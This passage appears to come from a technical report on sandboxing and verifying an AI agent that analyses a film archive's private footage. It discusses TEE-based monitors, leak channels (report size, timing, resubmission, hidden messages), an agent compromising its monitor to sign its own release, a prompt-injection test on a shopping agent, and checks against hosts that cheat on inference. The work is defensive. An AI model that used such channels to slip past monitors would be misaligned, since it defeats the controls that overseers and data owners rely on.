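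The archive should likewise say that it withheld 12 stills and that the rest may not be representative. The group should be able to withdraw the whole release if the gaps make the report misleading. Ball's policy records withdrawal as a separate outcome.

### Tired reviewers

At 20 seconds per still, one person would need two hours and 13 minutes to check 400 stills, and a second checker would need the same again. Most of OpenSAFELY's reviews took under 10 minutes, so its figures are little evidence of how well people concentrate through a review this long. An agent can also produce another 400 stills much faster than staff can check them.

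Time limits put pressure on reviewers. Tracekit Box lets up to 16 connections wait for approval at once, so if all 16 arrived together, one reviewer would have an average of 7.5 seconds for each before the two minutes ran out. Unanswered requests fail, so falling behind blocks useful work but does not let anything out. Approving everything to keep up is more dangerous. Majid acknowledges that even a precise record of an approval cannot prevent a rushed decision or a misleading preview.

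The archive can measure this problem by secretly mixing forbidden test stills into the queue. If staff catch 18 of 20, they are missing about 10 per cent and would probably let through one of the 12 stills in the example. The archive could then shorten shifts, add a second checker or limit how many stills an agent may submit.

### A host that benefits from refusing

The archive could keep the best stills to sell, suppress a report that shows its catalogue is full of mistakes, or hold everything until the group agrees to pay more. The group would be in a weak position by then, because it would already have sent its model and waited for the work.

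The manifest cannot show whether "no consent" was the true reason for a refusal. Another member of the archive's staff could correct a mistake on appeal, but would have the same employer and perhaps the same incentive. For a disputed file, the group needs a reviewer whom both sides accept and the archive allows to see the footage. The archive should keep the refused file unchanged until the appeal ends, and the contract should forbid the archive from using the agent's selection for its own benefit.

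If the origin's side makes the decision instead, the reviewer has little reason to suppress good results but may be too willing to release risky ones. In ERICA, for example, the lead researcher usually appoints the person who approves exports, although the organisation that supplied the data sometimes does.

### How broad the veto should be

The case for a broad veto is that nobody can list every harmful output in advance, especially when an agent chooses what to produce. The archive may also have promised people in its films more protection than the group knows about. A host can usually reverse a mistaken refusal but often can't undo a mistaken release. HIC has the right to refuse any model because new attacks keep appearing in the field.

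Supporters of a narrower veto can reply that a host with unlimited discretion never has to lie about its reasons, so nobody can show that it abused its power. Agreed grounds for refusal let the group check whether a refusal was justified and help it decide whether to send the job. They also make it harder for the archive to shape the research by releasing only the results it likes.

The disagreement is partly about whether unforeseen harm or self-interested refusal is the greater danger. For the film job, the archive could have a broad power to hold files and a narrower power to refuse them. It could hold any file for, say, 10 working days, but after that it would need either an agreed ground or the independent reviewer's support. If it was still unclear whether a file posed a serious risk to someone in the footage, the file would stay on hold, and the contract would determine who pays for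 the lost work.

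## Inspecting outputs that the host may not read

Suppose the research group objects to the archive's staff reading the film agent's report, because it contains unpublished findings and its wording would reveal much of what the secret prompts ask for. The group wants the agent to encrypt the report so that only the group can open it. The archive would then have to release a file it cannot read, written by a program that has processed the archive's unreleased footage.

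### Why a veto seems to require reading

As an argument, the conflict has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To veto an output because of its content, the host must know what the output contains.
2. If the origin keeps the output secret, the host does not know what it contains.
3. So either the host gives up its veto over content, or the origin gives up its secrecy.

The first premise is false. The archive needs the decision to depend on the report's content, but it does not have to read the report itself. A monitor that both sides have agreed on can read the report inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and give the archive only a verdict. The archive still has to trust the monitor, so this reduces the conflict but does not remove it.

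In the film job, this could work as follows:

1. The two sides agree on the monitor's code and rules, and each builds the monitor from the source code. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes software prepared so that everyone who builds it gets an identical copy, bit for bit, and therefore the same measurement.
2. The archive starts the agent and the monitor in separate protected areas. Each side uses attestation to check for itself that the machine has loaded the monitor it built.
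3. The group unlocks its model and prompts. The archive supplies the footage and a private list of names that must not leave the building.
4. The agent passes its report to the monitor, which is its only way out.
5. If the report breaks no rule, the monitor encrypts it with the group's public key and signs a "release" verdict. Otherwise it signs a "refuse" verdict and keeps the report inside.
6. The archive forwards an encrypted file only if it comes with a signed "release" verdict for that file.

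The archive never reads the report, and the group never sees the list of names. The archive can still refuse to forward any file, but it no longer has to refuse one just because it cannot read it.

### Where the monitor can sit

This arrangement adds an inspector to a two-way sandbox, and its strength depends on what separates the inspector from each side. *Stockade* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2021) compares three places to put a monitor that checks the system calls of a program running in an SGX enclave.

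The monitor can share the program's enclave. Only software then separates the two, so a flaw in that software could let the program take over its own monitor. AccTEE, which counts instructions for billing, has this layout, as does *TWINE* (Ménétrey, Pasin and colleagues, 2021), which runs WebAssembly programs inside SGX. A program in TWINE reaches the operating system only through a standard set of 45 functions, and the software behind them can, for example, limit the program to one folder. Ménétrey and colleagues call this layer a "mutually trusted demilitarised zone" because the program's supplier and the host can both review its code.

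The monitor can instead run outside the enclave, beside the host's operating system, but whoever controls the operating system can then alter the monitor. In the film job, the archive's administrators could also read everything the monitor reads, which would end the group's secrecy.

Stockade puts the monitor in its own enclave, where neither the program nor the operating system can change it and both can attest it. The monitor also checks the operating system's replies, because a hostile operating system can return false results that trick a program into exposing its secrets.

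The supplier of the program and the cloud provider agree on a policy file beforehand. The file sets an action for each system call, such as allowing it, logging it or killing the program. It can also list permitted and forbidden file paths. Both the program and the operating system can request a hash of the loaded policy from the monitor, so the archive could not substitute a different policy without detection.

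An ordinary SGX enclave can read and write unprotected memory around it, which would let a hostile agent bypass the monitor. Stockade therefore changes the processor to block that access, and lets two enclaves share a protected block of memory for their messages. Park and colleagues tested the design on emulated hardware, where it ran 1.4 to 19.5 per cent faster than earlier software sandboxes. Their guarantees exclude side channels. A system call filter can also verify that the agent is writing to a permitted file without detecting that the text identifies the mayor's brother. The archive would have to add a content check, which could run in the same separate enclave.

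### Confining a service that handles somebody else's secrets

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu et al., 2016) considers a person who wants a company to analyse her health data without learning anything about it. The company supplies the program and may also own the machine. An enclave alone does not protect her, because the program could signal her data to the operating system through the number, order or size of its requests.

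Ryoan removes most of the behaviour that such a program could vary:

- *Memory.* A validator examines the program's instructions before they run and rejects any program that could reach outside its own memory.
- *System calls.* Ryoan supplies files and memory from inside the enclave, so most requests never reach the operating system.
- *Output size.* The size of the output depends only on the size of the input.
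- *Repetition.* The program processes each input once, and Ryoan then clears its memory. It cannot save one customer's data and leak it during the next customer's job.

The rule on size is easy to adopt elsewhere. If the film agent's report could have any length up to 100,000 bytes, its length alone could carry about 16.6 bits of information. The monitor can remove this channel by padding every report to 100 kB.

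Hunt and colleagues write, "Everyone must trust Ryoan and SGX." They did not try to close hardware channels, such as the order in which a program uses memory pages. A program can also signal by how long it takes, although Ryoan limits this to once per request.

Ryoan does not have to judge what a result contains, because the result goes back to the person whose data it is. Lampson's customer also received results computed from their own data. In the film job, the footage belongs to the archive but the report goes to the group, so Ryoan's rules would stop the agent from signalling through the report's size but would not check its text.

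### Agent and monitor in one virtual machine

Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, gives the agent and its monitor different privileges within one confidential virtual machine. It uses a feature of AMD's processors that limits which memory each privilege level can reach:

- At the highest level, a small trusted program checks what the machine loads and sets the memory permissions.
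- At the middle level, one part of Omega handles the GPU and storage, and another starts the agents and enforces the policies.
- At the lowest level, the agents and the language model run in separate sandboxes.

One agent may combine a base model from one company, a fine-tuned add-on from another, code from a third and a policy from its user. Omega has to show which ones the agent used. It measures the platform once, measures each part when it first loads, and then adds hashes of the request, the user's policy and the result. Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, while adding the input and output took about 0.2 seconds. Reusing the earlier measurements therefore saves most of the attestation time on later requests.

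Omega's policies restrict which tools an agent may use, with what arguments and how often. In one test, a shopping agent read planted text stating that guitars must always be bought in pairs, but the policy allowed only one purchase. Across five kinds of attack, 90 to 100 per cent of attempts succeeded without a policy and none succeeded with one, though for one kind the policy relied on a person to confirm the action. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a typical request to the model.

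Blocking an attack did not fully restore the agent's usefulness. With GPT OSS 120B, the agent made the correct tool call in 99 per cent of ordinary cases, 71.2 per cent of cases with planted text, and 81 per cent of cases with both planted text and a policy. The researchers wrote each policy with the attack in mind, so an attack success rate of zero is probably a best case.

The tested prototype did not yet separate the privilege levels, which is a more serious gap. The results show that the rules block the bad calls, but not that a hostile agent could not reach the program enforcing them.

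### Agent and monitor in two virtual machines

*Airlock*, published in November 2026, puts the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines. Modified firmware connects the agent's machine only to the supervisor's, through memory that the host cannot read. Even if the agent takes over its machine's kernel, it still has to send every file and network request to the supervisor. The design resembles Stockade's separate enclave, but it can hold a complete agent with its usual tools.

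The researchers ran 12 tasks six times each, with and without the separation. The mean task time rose about 7 per cent, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. The agent's local work took a third longer, rising from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for its model. With an outside ledger recording the agent's actions, the mean task time rose to 95.0 seconds. Each new secure web connection waited about a quarter of a second for the ledger to confirm the record, and an average task opened 14.6 connections.

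No processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale, so the researchers measured these times on a development board that imitated the features in software. They did not check whether the agents' answers were correct. Airlock's guarantees do not cover wrong answers, denial of service, physical attacks or the misuse of any remote service that the policy permits.

The user who creates the agent writes Airlock's policy, and the host has no say in it. But the ledger links each policy to the attested machine, so an outsider can find out which rules apply to an agent. The researchers imagine a booking website doing this before it accepts an agent's booking, and the film archive could do the same before it supplies footage. The archive would still need a content check, because Airlock's supervisor decides by file path and network destination.

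### Jobs with several distrustful parties

A second archive might join the search, with neither archive allowed to see the other's footage. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) describe a system for jobs like this in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*. Each participant contributes code or data to one confidential virtual machine, and WebAssembly keeps the programs apart.

A document called the Commitment Manifest lists the participants, their programs, the data each program may use and the recipient of each output. Unlike the output manifest, which lists what a job has produced, it sets out what the job may do before it starts. A run has four stages:

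1. The participants negotiate the Commitment Manifest, and one of them submits it. The system locks it and rejects any replacement.
2. Every participant checks the attestation and a signed copy of the manifest before sending anything secret.
3. The system holds each program in quarantine, compares the access it requests with the manifest, and discards it if it requests more.
4. The system runs the combined programs and gives each output only to the recipient named in the manifest.

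Thijsman and colleagues contrast the lock with Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, where a vote can change the specification. With the lock, each archive can be sure that the others cannot loosen the rules after it has handed over its footage, but correcting a mistake in the rules means starting again.

2cVM controls who can send what to whom, but not what a permitted output contains. An agent with permission to write a report could still hide footage in it, and a hostile program might also leak information through delays. Thijsman and colleagues propose filters, supplied by the data owners, as future work. In the film job, the archive could give only its filter permission to write to the output folder, so that anything the agent delivered would have to pass through the filter.

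2cVM slowed matrix arithmetic by about 6 per cent and a small image classifier by 14 per cent, and roughly halved the speed of database lookups. The prototype does not verify the participants' identities or encrypt their connections, so it is not ready to handle real secrets.

### When the two sides share no trusted chip

All these systems require both sides to trust the same processor. Two rival governments might not agree on one. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed a way for an inspector to check an AI data centre without such a processor and without reading the operator's data:

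1. Devices on every cable between the cluster and the outside world compute hashes of the content that passes.
2. Only the hashes go to the inspector, over a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter, which divides the light without any electronics, gives the operator an identical copy. The operator can therefore confirm that the inspector receives hashes and nothing else.
3. The operator stores the original data.
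4. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to send the matching data to a facility that replays the work and checks it without showing it to the inspector.

The device on the cable also overwrites parts of the packet headers with random numbers. If one side chose these numbers alone, it could hide messages in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. If the operator commits to 1011 and the inspector to 0110, the result is 1101, with a 1 wherever their digits differ. Neither side can control the result, and both can check through their splitters that the device used it.

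For the film job, the group could bring its own locked server to the archive, and the archive could record whatever leaves the server. In a data centre that answers customers all day, an inspector would discover a leak only after the data had gone. The film job can wait, so the archive could hold the encrypted output until the facility has checked it, and veto its release if the check finds a leak.

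The facility also needs some protection. Cankaya and colleagues cite a design that uses confidential computing there, which would bring back the need for a chip that both sides trust. They also suggest replaying the work on identical, untrusted hardware and controlling its cables in the same way. They have not yet tested the full set-up, and it works only if data has no other route out of the building, such as radio signals or the power line. Hidden messages in the model's output would remain the largest leak.

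### Who writes the rules

The systems differ in who decides what the monitor enforces:

| System | Who sets the rules | What the rules cover |
|---|---|---|
| Stockade | The program's supplier and the host | System calls, file paths and network addresses |
| Ryoan | The owner of the data, within limits fixed by Ryoan | How the programs connect |
| Omega | The agent's supplier and its user | Tool calls and messages between agents |
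| Airlock | The agent's user | Files and network destinations |
| 2cVM | All participants | Programs, data and recipients of outputs |

The host has a say in Stockade, and in 2cVM if it takes part. To get a veto in Omega or Airlock, the archive would have to refuse to supply the footage unless it approved the policy.

The archive should not write the rules alone either, because it could use them to read the report indirectly. If it wrote a rule to refuse any report that mentions reel 212, it would learn from the verdict whether the report mentions that reel. With 20 well-chosen rules of this kind, applied one after another to the same report, the archive could single out one possibility among about a million (2²⁰). The two sides should therefore settle the rules before the job starts, and the monitor should give one verdict on the whole set of rules.

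The private list of names creates the same risk, because a list with only one name makes the job a query about that person. The archive could give the group a hash of the list before the job starts. If the group later suspects a trick, an independent reviewer could examine the list and use the hash to check that the archive has not changed it.

Some decisions do not fit any rule written in advance. The monitor could then return "undecided" and pass the report to a reviewer whom both sides accept. If that happened often, the group's secrecy would in practice depend on the reviewer's discretion.

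### Relying on a classifier whose inputs stay hidden

The archive can prove which check took place, but the proof doesn't show whether the check was effective. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used a TEE to sign proof that a known safety classifier had checked an agent's answer, without revealing the agent. Verification caught every simulated attempt to alter the classifier's code, the proof or the answer. Checking and answering took 25 to 38 per cent longer with the TEE.

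In Jin and colleagues' test, the classifier, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe items, and 41 per cent of its alarms were false. The proof would be valid even when the classifier was wrong, so they warn developers not to advertise it as evidence of safety. *KNOX* (2026), which signs an "allow" or "block" verdict before each action, makes a similar point. When an AI model is the judge, the signature establishes which model decided, what it saw and what it answered, but researchers have to measure separately how often the model is right.

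The archive can do some of that measuring itself before the job by running the monitor on reports of its own, some containing a forbidden detail, and counting the misses. It should also make sure that the classifier runs inside the TEE. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the classifier ran on an outside service, which in the film job would mean sending the report to that service before the classifier had approved its release.

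Such a test measures ordinary mistakes, but a hostile group can prepare for the monitor. Both sides have the monitor's code, so the group could privately rewrite sample reports until it found wording that passed, then train its agent to use that wording. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that any public classifier has this weakness.

The archive could instead supply a secret classifier and confine it so that it can return only "release" or "refuse". The group could confirm that the classifier is confined, but not that its decisions are fair. Here too, the archive could commit to a hash of the classifier beforehand and let an independent reviewer examine it if there is a dispute.

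A strict table of reel numbers, times and scene types avoids much of this difficulty, because the program that checks it is short enough for both sides to read in full. The group has to decide whether a free-form report is worth the risk of relying on a classifier with a known miss rate. Neither check would find every hidden message, because the theorem on hidden messages also applies inside a TEE.

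### What verdicts and timing give away

A single verdict gives the archive at most one bit about the report. A reason for a refusal would reveal more. The archive can also see the size of the encrypted file and measure how long the check took. If the monitor needs two seconds a page, an 80-second check suggests that the report has 40 pages.

An agent can also pass information to the group through timing, by writing a report that is quick or slow to check. If the delivery time can vary over ten minutes and the group notes it to the nearest second, the delay can carry about 9.2 bits. The monitor can deal with both leaks by padding the report to a fixed size and issuing its verdict at a fixed time, say 30 minutes after the job ends. Any check that takes longer would have to count as a refusal.

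Resubmission is more dangerous, because an agent that learned the verdict and could try again might put one name in each draft and find out which names are on the archive's private list. The agent should therefore get one attempt and never see the verdict. An honest group would sometimes lose a whole report over one careless sentence, so it might ask for a second attempt under a stricter format.

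### If the TEE fails

An archive that broke into the TEE could read the group's model, prompts and report, and could make the monitor sign any verdict. The group might never find out about the breach.

The agent could also break into the monitor from inside. It could then sign its own "release" verdict for a file full of footage, and the archive would see only a valid signature on an encrypted file. If staff could read the file, they might notice the footage. Sealed outputs therefore make the archive more dependent on the TEE than it would be if staff read every output.

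The archive should keep the controls that do not rely on the TEE, especially the lack of a network connection and the limit on output. If the group may seal all 300 MB of output, a compromised monitor could release about 1,000 stills at 300 kB each. Allowing it to seal only a 100 kB report would limit the leak to a third of one still, or a few small, poor-quality pictures. The rest of the output consists of stills and clips copied from the archive's own footage, so its staff can inspect them openly, although they will learn which scenes interested the group.

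## Checking that the work was done correctly

If the archive charges a fixed price, it earns more by skipping half the reels or replacing the group's model with a smaller one, and it could still return a plausible report. With attestation, the group could verify which program the archive had loaded, but only if the archive has a TEE and nobody has broken it. The group also needs checks that do not depend on the archive's hardware.

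### Faithful execution and a good answer

A host executes a workload *faithfully* if it runs the code and model it received, on the agreed inputs and settings, from start to finish, and returns what the run produced. A faithful run can still produce a wrong result. If the group's model misclassifies fairgrounds as markets, a faithful archive will return stills of fairgrounds. An archive that ignored the agent and had an experienced archivist write the report would not have executed the workload faithfully, even if the report was better.

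For some jobs, the origin can check the answer without checking how the host produced it. Tomašev and colleagues give mathematical proofs and formally verified code as examples, in contrast to open-ended research. The film report is closer to research, so the group has to check the execution instead.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money: using a smaller model, storing the model's numbers less precisely, skipping some of its layers, cutting the input short, changing the hidden instructions or reusing an old answer. The film archive could do all of these and could also leave out footage.

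### Running the job more than once

BOINC is software that lets members of the public lend computer time to research projects. Because a project cannot trust every volunteer, it can send the same job to two or more machines and accept a result only when enough of the returned results match. If too few match, it sends out another copy of the job.

Running a job on two machines doubles the computation, and matching results are good evidence only if the machines belong to different people. Suppose one person controls 10 per cent of the machines and returns the same false answer from all of them. Two machines picked at random will both belong to that person about 1 per cent of the time. Adding a third machine reduces the chance that all of them do to about 0.1 per cent, but takes three times the computation of a single run.

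*Refereed delegation* reduces the computation needed to settle disagreements. Two hosts run the job and record each step. If their results differ, a referee compares the records at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. Twenty comparisons can find the first difference among a million steps, and the referee then recomputes only that step. The method needs at least one honest host, and Song objects that a company with a secret model has no independent second host to offer.

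The film job has the same problem because only the archive has the footage. A second run on another of the archive's machines could catch a hardware fault, but not a dishonest archive.

### Random spot checks

If a host falsifies a share *f* of the items in a job and the origin checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false item is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 5 per cent of the items are false, the probability that 60 checks find at least one false item is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. If only 1 per cent are false, 60 checks find one about 45 per cent of the time, and the origin needs about 300 checks to reach 95 per cent. For a large job, the number of checks needed depends on the share of false items and hardly at all on the size of the job.

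The film job could use spot checks as follows:

1. The archive divides 100 hours of footage into 6,000 one-minute segments and records the agent's result for each.
2. It sends the group a hash of every result, so it cannot change them later.
3. The group picks 60 segments at random.
4. A reviewer whom both sides accept reruns the model on those segments inside the archive and compares the results.

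Because the reviewer repeats only 1 per cent of the work, it has only a 1 per cent chance of finding a single segment that the archive has falsified, perhaps to hide an embarrassing scene. Spot checks are good at catching a host that cuts corners to save money, but they will usually miss one that lies about something specific.

The host must not choose which parts of its work are checked or be able to predict them. Some systems let the host derive the choice from a hash of its own results, so that no outsider is needed. A dishonest host can then change a detail and try again until the choice misses its false items. Song allows for 2^64 such attempts. To catch a host that falsifies half the work, FlashProve-Next checks 105 samples in each of three groups. Each attempt then has a 2^−105 chance of escaping a group's checks, and the chance that any of 2^64 attempts escapes them is at most 2^−41.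 If an outsider chose the samples, seven would catch the same host 99 per cent of the time.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes spot checks used in training a reasoning model with text generated on machines its developers did not trust. Their validators could check the text up to 100 times faster than the machines produced it, and could save more time by checking only random batches. They rewarded valid batches and penalised invalid ones. The machines' owners did not know which batches the validators would check, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

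### Planted items with known answers

The group could instead film 60 clips of its own, run the agent on them on its own computers, and have them mixed in with the archive's footage. If the archive skips 5 per cent of all segments and cannot recognise the planted ones, it will skip at least one of them with the same 95 per cent probability. The group can check the results for the planted clips without seeing any of the archive's footage.

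Planted clips also help show whether the agent or the host is causing errors. If the agent missed six markets at home and misses the same six at the archive, the agent is at fault. If it misses another ten at the archive, the group has reason to complain.

The test clips are hard to hide. The archive knows its own collection, so the independent reviewer would have to mix them in, and they would need the same file format, film grain and length as the archive's scans. A host that recognises tests can behave well only during them. *DiFR* warns of this for commercial AI services. A customer can easily check answers produced at "temperature zero", where the model always picks its most likely token, so a dishonest provider could run the proper model for those requests and a cheaper one for all the others.

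### Why honest runs differ

Comparing results is harder when two machines that both did the work correctly can get different results. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. A computer that keeps three digits adds 100 + 0.4 and gets 100, then adds another 0.4 and still gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it then adds 100 + 0.8 and rounds the result to 101.

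Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, attributes differences in the order of calculations to the type of GPU, the software version and the *batch size*, which is the number of requests the GPU handles together. The resulting differences in output start out tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested a program that turns text into lists of numbers and found that changing the batch size shifted its outputs by about 0.0000001 with 32-bit numbers and 0.0001 with 16-bit numbers on a GPU.

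Small numerical differences between runs can change which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks, and so change the rest of the answer. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which researchers sent the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. A check that required identical text would have wrongly flagged an honest host most of the time.

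### Comparing the model's internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing numbers from inside the model. Rounding affects large values less than small ones, so for every 32 tokens the host records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer. It packs them into 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space all the values would take. The checker runs the same model on the finished text and counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its rough size. The check fails if more than 38 do. The checker also sets limits on smaller differences.

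TOPLOC made no errors in tests. Honest runs on different GPUs and software never had more than 28 differences. Runs with the wrong model had at least 125, and runs with a short added instruction to praise tacos had at least 67.

But the tests were easier than some real cases. A host that wants to save money is likely to *quantize* the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. Ong and colleagues tested whether TOPLOC could tell 16-bit from 32-bit numbers, and acknowledged that the margin between 16 and 8 bits was small. According to *DiFR*, TOPLOC's fixed limits fail to detect quantization. However, a classifier trained on the recorded values detected 4-bit models from a few tokens, so the values do contain evidence of quantization.

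Recorded values also don't show how the host chose the text. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a host could write any text, run the proper model over it afterwards to get matching values, and pass the check. A host could also write the text with a model that needs less compute and use the proper model only to produce the values.

### Comparing the tokens

Token-DiFR, one of two methods in *DiFR*, closes this gap with fixed-seed replay. The token that the model and seed together rank highest scores zero. Any other token's score is how far it fell short of the top token, up to a limit. Rounding causes occasional small shortfalls, while a different model causes larger and more frequent ones.

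The researchers tested three models with up to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups. They measured detection at false-alarm rates of up to 1 per cent, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 at detecting 4-bit models after 300 tokens. Quantizing only the model's cached data on earlier text to 8 bits was subtler and took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. One reason is that more than 95 per cent of a slightly altered model's tokens often match the original's.

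A simpler check, which measures only how likely the text is under the proper model, was easy to fool. When the researchers adjusted the randomness of a quantized model until its average likelihood matched the original's, the simpler check did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

Token-DiFR was weaker when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it failed in this setting to detect a slight increase in randomness or a mild, occasional error in choosing tokens. A version that gave more weight to rare, large shortfalls detected both.

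The second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values. It detected 4-bit models from two tokens and needed 25 to 75 per cent less data than earlier methods. The DiFR paper recommends using both methods for critical work, because only Token-DiFR checks how the host picked the tokens.

The checker needs the model's weights and its input. The group has the weights but not the footage, so it could rerun the model only on the stills that the archive releases. A dishonest archive could use the proper model for those stills and one that needs less compute for everything else, so the reviewer has to work inside the archive.

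### Tests that need only the text

Customers of commercial services often have neither the seed nor any internal values, but they can collect many answers and compare them statistically with answers from a trusted copy of the model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study that used such a test on 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave answers inconsistent with the original weights. Such inconsistencies do not prove fraud, because a service might quantize a model openly or misconfigure it by accident.

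*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods for AI services, reports a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent for this test across a range of changes. Results also vary with the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a text classifier perfectly distinguished a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from the original, but did no better than guessing with the 8-billion-parameter model.

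### Repeating a run exactly

Cankaya argues that checkers can often require results to match exactly. In his tests, ordinary software gave bit-for-bit identical results whenever the GPU type, software, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size were the same. Most of these stay fixed while a service runs, so the host only has to record one extra number, the batch size, each time it runs the model. The exception was some software for quantized models, because its order of addition depends on which part of the GPU finishes first.

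The checker may not need the same GPU. Cankaya's program imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor and reproduced a complete pass through a model with 4 billion parameters.

*DiFR* describes exact repetition as rarely achievable in practice. This is compatible with Cankaya's view, because *DiFR* addresses customers comparing many services with different equipment, whereas Cankaya assumes a host that discloses its set-up. The film archive can easily disclose its set-up, since it runs one agent on one GPU. The reviewer could then use the same type of GPU and treat any difference as a fault to explain.

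### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets someone confirm that a particular model produced a particular output without running the model again. The main steps are:

1. The host uses a version of the model that works entirely in whole numbers, with a fixed rule for every rounding.
2. It publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short value like a hash that prevents it from changing them later.
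3. It runs the model, records the intermediate values and commits to them too.
4. It expresses the claim that every step is correct as equations between polynomials.
5. The checker tests these equations at random points.

Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, so a point chosen at random from a huge range will almost certainly expose a false claim by the host. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws these points from about 2^124 possible values.

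Proofs have become much faster. Solberg cites a 2024 system that took up to 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Sable, published in November 2026, proves 4,096 tokens of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Generating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

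Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on 2 November. Solberg reports that it handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token. On one GPU, FlashProve proves about 111 tokens a second when processing 24 passages of 1,024 tokens together. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times. Sable's figure has a different baseline, so the two can't be used to compare the systems' efficiency.

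FlashProve hides the model's weights, but by default it checks only the token that follows the passage, and it does not check the random sampling of tokens. Sable checks every token, the random sampling and the point at which the answer stops. However, each proof reveals a little about the model, and closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

Song objects that FlashProve and several earlier systems prove the computation of a whole-number copy of the model, while services normally run a version with ordinary rounding. An honest host might therefore be unable to prove the answer it sent. Sable also needs a whole-number version, and Solberg's solution is to have the host serve that version to users. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version's most likely token matched the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions, but for two newer Qwen models, its scores on two standard tests were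 within 1.7 percentage points of the original's. FlashProve-Next keeps the ordinary version and proves a random sample of the work within set tolerances. At its default setting, a host could skip just under half the computation and still pass.

If the film agent used all of its two GPU-hours to run its model and a proof took 41 to 50 times as long, the proof would need 82 to 100 GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, checking a $6 job would cost $246 to $300. The proof system would also have to conceal the model's input to keep the footage hidden from the group. The proof would not show that the input was genuine, because the archive could run the model on blank frames and correctly prove that the model found no markets.

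### Why whole agent runs are harder to check

The methods above check single calls to a model. An agent makes many calls, and each depends on what happened before. Suppose an agent makes 200 choices and each has a 1 per cent chance of coming out differently when an honest host repeats the job. The whole run will then match only 13 per cent of the time (0.99^200). After the first difference, the two agents may open different reels and write different reports, so comparing the reports does little to show whether either host cheated.

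Live tools make the work even harder to check, because they may return different results when the checker calls them again. The checker also cannot repeat an action such as ordering a scan without ordering a second scan.

The checker can verify a long run one step at a time if the host records what the model received at each step, what it answered, which tool it called and what the tool returned. Each entry also includes a hash of the previous one, and the host signs the last entry when the job ends. To check a step, the checker gives the model the recorded input and compares its answer with the recorded one, without contacting any tool. Because each step starts from the recorded input, an answer that differs for innocent reasons no longer disrupts the comparison of later steps. The checker can also pick steps at random, so the formula for spot checks applies again.

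The signature prevents the archive from changing its account after it learns which steps the group will check. The account could still be false because, as Song says of signed receipts, the signer is the party under suspicion. If the archive's catalogue gave the agent a false date, the record would preserve it. A reply signed by an independent service is better evidence because the archive cannot forge it. For the footage, the archive could send hashes of all the agreed reels to the group before the job. The reviewer could then confirm that the recorded frames came from those reels and that the archive did not leave any out.

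The archive could also run the agent ten times and submit the record of the run it liked best, and every step in that record would pass the check. If the group supplies the seed and the inputs are fixed, honest runs can't differ much, but the archive could still influence the agent by delaying a tool's replies. The harness can prevent this by giving the agent tool replies in a fixed order and hiding the clock from it.

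### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they cost, what they rely on and which kinds of cheating they catch:

| Method | Extra cost | What it relies on | Cheating it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A full run for each copy | Separate hosts that do not collude and may all see the inputs | Almost any change to the result |
| Random spot checks | The share of the work that the checker repeats | A choice the host cannot predict | Frequent cheating, but seldom a single lie |
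| Planted items | A little extra work | Items the host cannot recognise | Frequent skipping or substitution |
| Text-only tests | Many sample answers | A trusted copy of the model | Large changes to the model, and some small ones |
| Internal values | A few bytes per token and a quick rerun | The weights and the input | A different model or prompt, and most quantization |
| Token comparison | A quick rerun | The weights, input and seed | The same, and dishonest choices of tokens |
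| Exact repetition | A rerun and a record of the set-up | The same, and an honest range of results narrowed to one | Any change that affects the result |
| Cryptographic proof | About 40 to 95 times the cost of running the model | Sound cryptography and a whole-number version of the model | Any change to the part of the run that the proof covers |
| Signed record | Storage | Tool replies that were true when the host recorded them | Later changes to the account of a run |

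For the film job, the cheapest strong combination is a signed record, hashes of the reels and a reviewer who exactly repeats the agent's work on 60 random segments. The group could also choose a few segments itself, such as those from years in which the agent found surprisingly little. This would be more likely to catch a targeted lie than random checks alone, provided the group can guess what the archive would want to hide.

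## Payment, records and responsibility

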